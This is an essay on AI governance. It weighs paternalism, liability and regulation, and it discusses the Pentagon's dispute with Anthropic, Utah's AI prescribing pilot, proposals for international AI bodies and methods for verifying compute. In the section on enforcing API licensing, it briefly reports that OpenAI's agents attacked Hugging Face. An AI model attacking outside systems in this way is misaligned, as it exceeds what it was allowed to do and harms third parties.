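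The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. It may try to persuade him for his own good, but not compel him. Part of Mill's case is that people usually care more about their own lives, and know more about them, than anyone else does. He thought that when the public interferes in someone's private affairs, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place.

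Mill's examples show how much regulation he would accept. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, an official may pull him back, since the man presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky and the man knows it, the decision is his. The state could also make shops label poisons and record who bought them. But Mill objected to demanding a doctor's certificate from every buyer, because this would always make the poison more expensive and sometimes stop people from getting it for a legitimate use.

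Mill gives companies less protection than one might expect, because he regarded selling to the public as a social act that affects other people, which the state may in principle control. He favoured free trade for a practical reason: he thought it produced cheaper and better goods. That might not be true in a particular market.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place that officials can't know. For example, a nurse who uses a chatbot to draft handover notes knows which mistakes would matter on her ward tonight, but no agency could collect such facts from every ward in time to use them. Hayek concluded that people can use this knowledge only if they make the decisions that depend on it, or actively help to make them.

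Prices let people coordinate without sharing everything they know. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. But prices leave out externalities. For example, if an AI model slightly raises the risk of an epidemic, nobody charges its developer for that risk.

People also make mistakes about their own lives. In *The Storrs Lectures*, Cass Sunstein cites growing evidence that people sometimes choose against their own interest for identifiable reasons, even when the stakes are high. He thinks this raises doubts about Mill's principle. The economist Edward Glaeser had answered an earlier version of this argument in *Paternalism and Psychology* (2006) by pointing out that officials have the same mental limits as everyone else and usually weaker reasons to overcome them.

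In the first of Glaeser's three simple models, consumers and officials can both spend effort on finding the truth. Suppose an hour's research costs $50 in time and raises a patient's chance of choosing the right treatment by 10 percentage points, and the right choice is worth $1,000. The patient gains $100 on average, so he does the research. An official who gives the patient's welfare a tenth as much weight would value the same research at $10 and wouldn't do it. Glaeser concedes that the result could reverse if one piece of research serves many people. If the official's hour helped 1,000 patients, it would be worth $10,000 to the official even at the lower weight. Officials therefore have the advantage on questions with one answer for everybody, such as whether a drug damages the liver.

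In the second model, companies spread the errors. A company has to advertise heavily to mislead millions of consumers, but it may need to persuade only a few officials. American health companies and organisations spent $209 million on lobbying in 2000, while Pfizer alone spent $2.96 billion on advertising in 2004. Glaeser admits that these figures show how much companies spend, not how much it costs to change a mind. He also says that divided government gives some protection, since a company may have to persuade legislators and judges too. The result resembles regulatory capture, except that the officials may be honestly mistaken.

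The third model concerns voters. Even a voter with a 5 per cent chance of deciding an election, which is unrealistically high, has only a twentieth as much incentive to become informed as when choosing for himself. Glaeser cites a 1998 poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought their government spent more on foreign aid than on Medicare, the health programme for older people.

Experiments mostly support Glaeser's assumption that incentives reduce error, but one that he cites shows an exception. The psychologists Robert Baron, Joseph Vandello and Bethany Brunsman tested how readily people go along with a group that gives a wrong answer. Higher stakes made people less likely to follow the group when the task was easy, but more likely to when it was hard. Judging whether an AI model is safe is hard, so a strong personal incentive may not help a customer much.

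Regulators have biases of their own. Viscusi and Gayer argue in *Behavioral Public Choice* that the public's mistakes also reach officials through political pressure. If people overestimate vivid dangers, they will ask the government to act on those first. An agency that gives in might impose strict rules after one shocking chatbot conversation and neglect a less dramatic fault that harms more people. Its mistake would affect everyone, not mainly the person who misjudged the danger, as when a consumer makes it.

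### The US government and Anthropic

Officials may also have political motives. Anthropic sold Claude for national security work, but its contracts prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises what happened next, based on a court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

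Croxton (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Roytburg reports that the administration also stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The government's stated reason was that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model fail in military operations. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington accepted this argument by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions"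 as this kind of risk.

Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, had reached a very different conclusion in August in a separate case about a parallel designation. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her finding that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it. She saw no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. Her ruling was still in effect when the appeals court decided the Washington case.

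On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear its case. Its petition argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse thinks the judges will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

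The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in software it can depend on and, like any customer, may reject a supplier's terms. It could have done that by buying from someone else. But the label also stops other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Even if the appeals court is right about the law, the case gives other developers a reason to hesitate before they refuse or criticise the government.

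### Shavell's four tests

A government can rely on liability instead of approving each decision in advance. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Steven Shavell proposed four tests for choosing between these approaches.

The answer depends partly on who knows more about the risk. A factory owner usually knows his machines better than an inspector does. This favours liability, which leaves the decision to the owner. A regulator may know more when the risk takes expensive research to understand.

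The second test is whether the injurer can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. A lawsuit can take only the $30,000, so the threat of one gives him too little reason to be careful.

Shavell's third test is whether the victims would sue. They may not know who harmed them, or each may have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Courts can partly correct for this by raising damages. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that if only half of injurers ever have to pay, doubling the damages restores the right incentive. But this works only if the injurer can afford the larger sum.

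The last test is the cost of running each system. Courts have to act only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit safe factories as well as dangerous ones. But Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time cost at least a dollar for every dollar that victims receive in lawsuits.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that governments generally do best to use both regulation and liability. Regulators lack information, which makes their rules imprecise, and liability is weaker when those who cause harm might escape paying for it. Each method can therefore compensate for some of the other's faults.

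### A firm that can't pay for the harm

Suppose releasing a model early would earn a firm $500 million but carry a 0.1 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion of harm to other people. The expected harm is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion, so society's expected net loss is $500 million. But the firm can lose at most the $200 billion it owns, because its shareholders don't have to cover the rest. Its expected loss from the harm is therefore 0.001 × $200 billion, or $200 million. That leaves the firm with an expected gain of $300 million, so if it cares only about money, it will release the model.

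Harsher penalties would make no difference, because the firm has nothing more to lose. The threat of liability would outweigh the gain only if the firm were worth more than $500 billion. Shavell makes the same point with the example of an electricity company that has $100 million in assets and builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

The form of liability can still affect whether a firm takes precautions. Strict liability makes a firm pay for any harm it causes, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it was careless. Suppose a test costing $150 million would halve the risk, saving society $500 million in expected harm. Under strict liability, the firm would skip the test because it would save only $100 million, half of its expected loss. Under a negligence rule, a firm that ran the test could escape liability and save the full $200 million, so the test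 would be worth its cost. This requires courts to know that a careful firm would run such a test. If the test cost $250 million, the firm would skip it under either rule.

The example is a strong argument for outside control because it shows that the firm has a reason to ignore most of the harm. A regulator can compare the $500 million gain with the full $1 billion, regardless of the firm's assets, but it may still misjudge the danger. Society breaks even when the chance of disaster is 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000, and nobody can reliably distinguish one in 2,000 from one in 1,000 for a model that has never left the laboratory.

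### Private disorder and state abuse

The Pentagon case and the trillion-dollar example illustrate opposite dangers. *The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) puts both into one framework. It uses "disorder" for harm that private people do to each other, including fraud, accidents and monopoly pricing. It uses "dictatorship" for harm that the state does, or that private interests do through the state, even in a democracy. Giving the state more power usually reduces disorder and increases dictatorship.

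The economists rank four ways of controlling business by how much power they give the state: market discipline, lawsuits, regulation and state ownership. The best choice is the one with the lowest total loss. The figures in this table are invented to show how the choice works.

| Method | Loss from disorder | Loss from state abuse | Total | Total if abuse is twice as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
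| Market discipline | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Lawsuits | 60 | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Regulation | 30 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| State ownership | 20 | 70 | 90 | 160 |

Regulation is best with the first set of figures. If the government is twice as prone to abuse, lawsuits become the better choice, even though the danger from private firms is unchanged. So two people who agree about the risks of AI could disagree about regulating it because one trusts the government less.

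Djankov and colleagues think the case for regulation is strongest when one side of a dispute is much more powerful than the other. In their example, Americans before 1900 mostly settled commercial disputes in court. Railways and other large companies then grew rich enough to hire better lawyers than the people they injured, and sometimes to bribe judges. Between 1887 and 1917, regulators took over much of the courts' work, including oversight of railway prices and the safety of food and drugs. The economists believe the change was efficient even though it also created more opportunities for capture.

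Glaeser helped to write both this paper and the essay against paternalism, and the two differ on how easily companies can mislead officials. The essay says that a few officials are cheaper to persuade than millions of consumers. The joint paper suggests that an expert agency with a clear mission may be harder to corrupt than a judge with no particular interest in the subject. Both could be true, because the essay compares officials with consumers and the joint paper with courts.

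### How accurate are drug regulators?

Drug approval offers some of the best evidence on regulators' accuracy. A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that is useless or harmful (a type I error) or by rejecting one that works (a type II error). With the same clinical trial, reducing the chance of one error increases the chance of the other.

Suppose a regulator reviews 100 drugs, half of which work. Under a strict standard, a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing its trial and a useful one has a 70 per cent chance, so the regulator approves about one useless drug and rejects 15 useful ones. If it relaxes the standard so that a useless drug has a 25 per cent chance, about 96 per cent of the useful ones would pass the same trials. The regulator would approve 12 or 13 useless drugs and reject only two that work. The relaxed standard is better if the disease kills quickly and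 there is no other treatment. For a mild illness it is probably worse, because more people would suffer side effects from drugs that don't work.

Officials have a personal reason to prefer the strict standard, because journalists can find the victims of a bad drug but nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a rejected drug had been on sale.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how much strict drug regulation harms patients. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman found little sign that the law had kept many ineffective drugs off the market, and estimated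 that the law's net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases.

Peltzman probably blamed the law for too much of the fall. Research may have been getting harder anyway, and companies were adjusting to new scientific standards. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain to test this in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). The productivity of drug research fell in both countries but further in the United States, so regulation probably explains part of the decline. Safety rules also had benefits, since an American official had already kept thalidomide off the market under the older law, which required evidence of safety.

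In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked how strict the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, should be about drugs for different diseases. By convention, a useless drug should have no more than a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a trial. The researchers used data on the death and disability each disease causes to calculate the threshold that would do the least expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, it was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, so the usual standard is far too strict. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, so the usual standard is slightly too lax.

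The FDA already shows some flexibility with deadly diseases, which may narrow the gap in practice. But the calculation suggests that a single standard for all drugs will be too strict for some and too lenient for others, and the same would probably be true of a single standard for all AI products. An AI regulator would also have worse evidence, because a drug company can compare 500 patients who take its drug with 500 others, but nobody can run a trial to see how often a model causes a catastrophe.

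### Choosing a chatbot

Someone choosing a chatbot for work or study knows what he needs it for and can try several in an afternoon. If he chooses badly, he loses a little money and switches. Mill, Hayek and Glaeser would leave this decision to him, and the evidence on drugs gives no reason to think an official would choose better.

A chatbot user can't see some things that matter, such as how the company stores his conversations or how often the model invents facts on subjects he knows nothing about. Shavell notes that customers who understand a product's risks pay less for a risky one, which gives the seller a reason to improve it even without liability. That incentive is weaker when customers don't understand the risks. A government could require companies to publish standard test results, much as Mill wanted poisons labelled, and still let adults buy what they like. Mill did not apply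 his principle of liberty to children, so it doesn't rule out stricter rules for them.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

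The patient knows how much the acne bothers her and what a doctor's visit would cost. She probably doesn't know which treatments are unsuitable during pregnancy, or whether the spots are acne. Liability would give some protection, since even a small company could probably pay compensation for a bad rash. Liability would work less well if the system mistook a more serious condition for acne, because the patient might not discover the error for months. The facts about each treatment are the same for everyone, so the state can have experts study them once. Glaeser allows an exception for this kind of case.

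Utah's staged approach also produces evidence about how often the AI system makes serious errors. If physicians found none in the first 100 cases, they could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 3 per cent. After 500 cases without a serious error, the limit would fall to about 0.6 per cent. That may be good enough for acne cream, but it would be a poor basis for letting an AI system prescribe strong painkillers, where an error rate of one in 200 could kill people.

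The pilot therefore avoids much of the harm of forbidding an experiment, while limiting what can go wrong. Patients who prefer a doctor can still see one. Mill would probably have questioned why adults need a prescription for acne cream, but he might have approved of the pilot because the state is adding a choice.

### Releasing a dangerous model

When a developer decides whether to release a dangerous AI model, the individuals making the choice are a few executives deciding for everyone else. Mill's principle doesn't protect their freedom to do this, because the harm falls on others. Glaeser's first model doesn't favour leaving the decision to them either, because an executive, like an official, may give a stranger's welfare much less weight than the stranger would.

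The executives do have one advantage in Shavell's terms, because they know their model better than any official does. A regulator could reduce this advantage by demanding test results and access to the company's staff, though it would have to rely partly on people who want the release to go ahead.

The other three tests favour regulation. A catastrophe could cost far more than the developer owns. The victims might also find it hard to sue, because they probably wouldn't know which model a terrorist had used to design a weapon. If they had an even chance of winning, the firm in the trillion-dollar example would expect to lose $100 million instead of $200 million, and doubling the damages wouldn't help because the firm couldn't pay them. Compulsory insurance might cover some of the gap. The cost of running a regulator matters less here than in most industries, because there are few frontier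 developers to inspect. An agency with a budget of $100 million a year would be worth the money if it stopped one such release every five years.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) describes another problem with leaving the decision to several developers. Suppose five developers can each build the same dangerous model, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. A single regulator no wiser than they are would make the mistake 10 per cent of the time. Hayek's argument that many separate decisions use more knowledge than one central decision is little help when the most optimistic developer decides for everybody.

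By the same reasoning, a regulator does more harm than a single developer when it wrongly blocks a safe model. If five developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly holding back a safe model, all five would almost never do so at once, while a single regulator with the same error rate would block it 10 per cent of the time. The case for regulation is therefore much stronger for models that could do irreversible damage than for models in general. Even for those models, the Anthropic dispute is a reason to limit the regulator to stated dangers and let a court examine its evidence.

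### Who has the right to decide?

A decision can be correct even if the person who made it had no right to make it. OpenAI's executives may well judge the risks of a new model better than a committee of senators would. But the people who might die if the executives are wrong never gave them that authority and can't remove them. Congress has a much better claim to decide, but it could easily decide badly. Likewise, an adult has the right to choose his own acne cream, even if he chooses a useless one.

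Opinion polls are better evidence of whether decisions are legitimate than of whether they are accurate. In October 2026 AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported that 64 per cent of American adults thought development was too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent thought it was too slow. Companies are therefore developing AI faster than most of the public wants, but the poll doesn't establish who should set the pace instead.

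In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. When asked who should test AI systems, 72 per cent chose independent experts, far more than chose the government or the companies themselves. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 62 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

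Many Americans evidently want rules without much trusting the people who would write them. These views are compatible, because someone can distrust both the company and the government and still prefer that each has to convince the other. Glaeser would add that people have little reason to think hard about what they tell a pollster, since their answer has no consequences for them, and that most have never had to weigh a delayed medicine against a small chance of disaster. Polls like these give a government good grounds for claiming the authority to regulate AI, but not for deciding how strict to be. They also cover only Americans, although a dangerous model released in San Francisco could harm people who have no vote in American elections.

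## What would a global AI supervisory body do?

A global supervisory body could give people in other countries some protection against the risks that American and Chinese companies take. Several international AI bodies already exist, but none can inspect a developer's models or punish anyone for breaking a rule. Some of the best-known proposals for a global body wouldn't give it these powers either.

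### The bodies that already exist

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 expert members, according to its entry in an OECD database (*Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, 2026). The panel can only advise, so companies can refuse to share their data with it, which is a serious handicap. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, cites researchers who think a panel on digital technology would have a harder job than the UN's climate panel, because climate scientists have plenty of data while technology companies often restrict access to theirs.

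In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against, the Associated Press reported. The American delegate argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The United States has no veto in the General Assembly, but many of the models the panel most needs to study belong to American companies.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026. Governments, companies and researchers meet there for two days a year to exchange experience. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) explains that the Dialogue doesn't negotiate treaties and that the UN gave it no new money from the regular budget. Its main achievement so far may be wider participation. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any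 discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science comes closest to doing inspections. It links government institutes that test AI models, including Britain's AI Security Institute. Nine countries and the European Union founded it in 2024 under another name. Its members compare methods and run some tests together. An institute can examine a closed model if the developer agrees or national law requires it. But membership doesn't give a Japanese institute the right to enter an American laboratory.

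### Two appeals in November 2026

On 23 November, at the end of a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He wanted them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that can't put these into practice alone. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Guterres didn't say which institution would provide the oversight. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to negotiate.

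Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a developer's models in an emergency, and said it should be a condition of the sale. A small country could use such a switch by itself to stop using a dangerous product, but the switch wouldn't stop an AI agent abroad from attacking one of the country's banks. Mottley agreed that the developer should have to pay for the damage from such an attack.

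Two weeks before the Barbados summit, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a joint declaration by governments and companies. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting a model down, even during training. They promised to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration also calls for rapid alerts about serious incidents.

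Supervision under the Paris Call remains national, because companies must follow standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. The signatories' only step towards an international mechanism was to recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk.

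Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies among the signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. By the Barbados summit, Macron was claiming 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign at the meeting, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. Macron wants countries to make access to their markets conditional on accepting the declaration's principles. If large markets did this, the declaration would gain some of the force it lacks.

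### Seven kinds of institution

Maas and Villalobos sort international institutions into seven models by what they do. Two of these already exist for AI. The UN panel builds scientific consensus, and the Global Dialogue tries to build political consensus and shared norms.

The third model coordinates national policy and regulation, for example by getting countries to accept the same test results. The fourth enforces standards or restrictions, and is the only one that clearly fits the definition of a global supervisory body. The fifth stabilises a situation or responds to emergencies, which is roughly the purpose of the rapid alerts in the Paris Call. The sixth carries out joint research, and the seventh distributes benefits, such as access to computing power.

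One body can combine several of these functions. Maas and Villalobos ask whether AI needs a body with two mandates, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states don't divert it to weapons. They also leave open whether members should decide by consensus or by simple majority. Consensus would let any member block a decision, including a finding against itself.

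### Agencies without inspectors

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026). It would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments learn to regulate, and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. They say it wouldn't license every model, which leaves room for licensing some, but none of the tasks they list involves licensing, inspections or penalties.

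Chesterman and Hall would start with a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies, because they think waiting for unanimity would lead to paralysis. They name Britain, France, India, Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states among the countries that could build momentum. The agency would need the United States and China in the long run, but neither could delay its start. Chesterman and Hall don't specify how the agency would vote or who would pay for it.

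In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global AI body that the United States would lead and China would join. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report, lists its likely tasks as developing safety benchmarks, sharing information about vulnerabilities and coordinating policy on high-risk uses. A body could do all of this without inspecting anyone, so "watchdog" overstates its role. In the *Financial Times* on 2 July, Altman called for a "simple framework" that again included an American-led forum of governments, technical experts and others. Chesterman and Hall objected that his article left out the UN.

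These designs differ mainly in who their first members would be. A coalition of middle powers could write standards and test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but to examine a closed American model it would need the developer's consent or some control over its sales. OpenAI's version would include the two governments with direct authority over most frontier developers. But it also depends on American leadership, and the Trump administration has since told the Security Council that it doesn't want a new global governance structure.

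### China's organisation

China has gone furthest in setting up a new body. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones among the founders.

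China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, as reported in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later the foreign ministry said China was the first country to ratify and that the number of founding members had reached 38. It was still working to get the organisation running, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language service.

The ministry said that the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and on building capacity in poorer countries. That puts it closest to the institutional models that coordinate policy and distribute benefits. The ministry's summary of the agreement also mentions global governance and safe development, but no inspections, penalties or voting rules. The organisation may benefit members that want cheaper access to AI, but its published aims include no way for a member worried about a Chinese developer's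 next model to have it checked.

### Treaty bodies with binding rules

Some academics have proposed stronger bodies. In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Jianyun Huang uses the name of China's organisation for his own, more ambitious design. States would first sign a general treaty, then add protocols with more specific duties as they agreed on them. The organisation could set binding safety standards for high-risk civilian uses and monitor members' compliance. Military AI would need separate treaties.

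Every state would have equal standing in Huang's plenary assembly. If each had one vote and all 193 UN members joined, the United States and China would together hold two of the 193 votes. He would add expert committees, a council for civil society, and separate bodies for testing frontier models and sharing computing power, each with its own voting rules. Richer members would finance a fund to transfer technology to poorer ones.

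Huang says less about who would pay the inspectors. The usual formula is the one for the UN's regular budget, under which the United States currently must pay 22 per cent and China about 20 per cent. If a supervisory body cost $200 million a year and used the same shares, the two countries with the most to inspect would owe about $84 million. Either could weaken the inspectors by paying late.

In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, Bayer (2026) calls for the European Union to lead a body that deals only with frontier risks. States, industry, researchers and civil society would have equal representation. If each held a quarter of the votes, the three non-state groups together could outvote all the world's governments, which governments might find hard to accept.

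Companies mostly use frontier models through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one piece of software use another. Bayer proposes an unusual method of enforcement, in which the supervisory body would license these connections, possibly under a special internet domain. The body could then, without relying on a government, cut off a developer or customer that broke the rules. This might work well against misuse by paying customers, but it wouldn't affect someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model, or a developer using its own model internally, as OpenAI was when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

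### A treaty against superintelligence

Some campaigners want governments to ban the most dangerous AI instead of supervising its development. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, without waiting for another warning. Lawmakers in Britain and the United States have introduced bills to do this, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Burnham to back Alex Sobel's bill, but that the government replied that a ban wasn't the right approach.

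The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted an international version. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold at which Anthropic's proposed rules would begin to apply. People could keep using existing models.

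The draft would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. The H100, introduced in 2022, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40 per cent of that. Sixteen of them could therefore perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, and would need about five years to reach the limit. A group small enough to escape monitoring would thus be too slow to break the ban unless someone secretly linked it to others.

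Because training methods keep getting more efficient, Scher and colleagues would also ban some kinds of AI research, which is much more intrusive than limiting data centres. Their draft would allow members to act against a country that went ahead anyway, using force as a last resort. They think the agreement could have prevented superintelligence if states had adopted it at the time, but acknowledge that the political will didn't exist and that progress in AI might make the limits less effective.

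### Jurisdictional certification

Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed a less direct form of supervision, called jurisdictional certification, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify countries' regulation, and the countries would regulate the companies. The proposal draws on international arrangements for aviation, shipping and preventing money laundering.

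States would begin by agreeing on minimum standards for national regulation. Suppose one standard requires independent testing of every frontier model before release. Canada would write that requirement into its own law, and a Canadian regulator would apply it to Canadian developers. The international body would have no direct authority over those developers.

The body would then audit Canada. Auditors could check that the law covers everything in the standard and that the regulator has enough qualified staff. They could also ask for the files on several recent models, which should show whether the regulator let a company release a model that had failed its test. A good audit would have to look for such cases, since a country with an excellent law can easily have a regulator too timid to enforce it.

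If Canada passed, the body would certify it. If Canada failed and didn't correct the faults, certified countries would stop importing its AI products and other goods whose production relied on them. They could also stop exporting AI chips to Canada. Trager and colleagues suggest making both restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified one could lose its own certificate.

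The threat of exclusion works only if the certified market is large enough. Suppose lax rules save a country's developers $500 million a year, while sales to certified countries earn them $2 billion a year in profit. Exclusion would cost four times what the lax rules save, so the country has a strong reason to comply. If certified countries bought only a tenth as much, exclusion would cost $200 million, and the country would do better to stay out.

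A scheme that included the United States from the start would have great influence over almost everyone else, because American companies design most of the chips. To bring in a reluctant United States, a scheme would have to rely on access to foreign customers instead. Macron's idea of making market access conditional also relies on this, though his declaration does not set up a body to decide who has complied.

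Certification has practical advantages for governments worried about sovereignty or secrecy. They would keep control of their own companies, and auditors would mostly read regulators' files, not a developer's code. But the trade restrictions could be hard to apply, because customs officers inspecting a car can't see whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design its brakes. Members might have to begin with AI services sold directly to customers, which are much easier to identify. The scheme also leaves out military AI.

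### What inspectors could check

Certification and a ban both depend on verification, which means outsiders checking that a company or state is keeping a commitment. Large-scale AI is easier to verify than most software because it needs physical chips and data centres. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most advanced AI chips. Camelli and de Mooij cite figures showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and that more than 150 countries have none.

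An international register could record each chip's serial number when it leaves the factory and each later change of owner. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and compare the chips there with the register. A trusted server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded signal and timing the reply, a method that Asher Brass and Onni Aarne examined in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server.

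Large data centres are difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 H100s needs roughly 140 megawatts of electricity, including cooling, and satellites can see the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. The number of chips also limits how much training a developer could have done. With 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their top speed, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about a month, so a developer that had those chips for only a week couldn't have completed the run on them.

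Inspectors need records to find out what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips and check that the snapshots matched the training run the developer had declared. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and uses 1 per cent of them for a forbidden run. If every chip used in that run kept a snapshot, a random sample of 300 registered chips would have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one with a snapshot from the run.

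Inspectors can also partly check test results by repeating a developer's tests on the same model and comparing the scores. To make sure customers get the version that passed, they can compute a short digital fingerprint of the model's parameters, which changes if anyone alters even one parameter. The inspectors could do this on a secured computer inside the developer's building, so the parameters never leave it.

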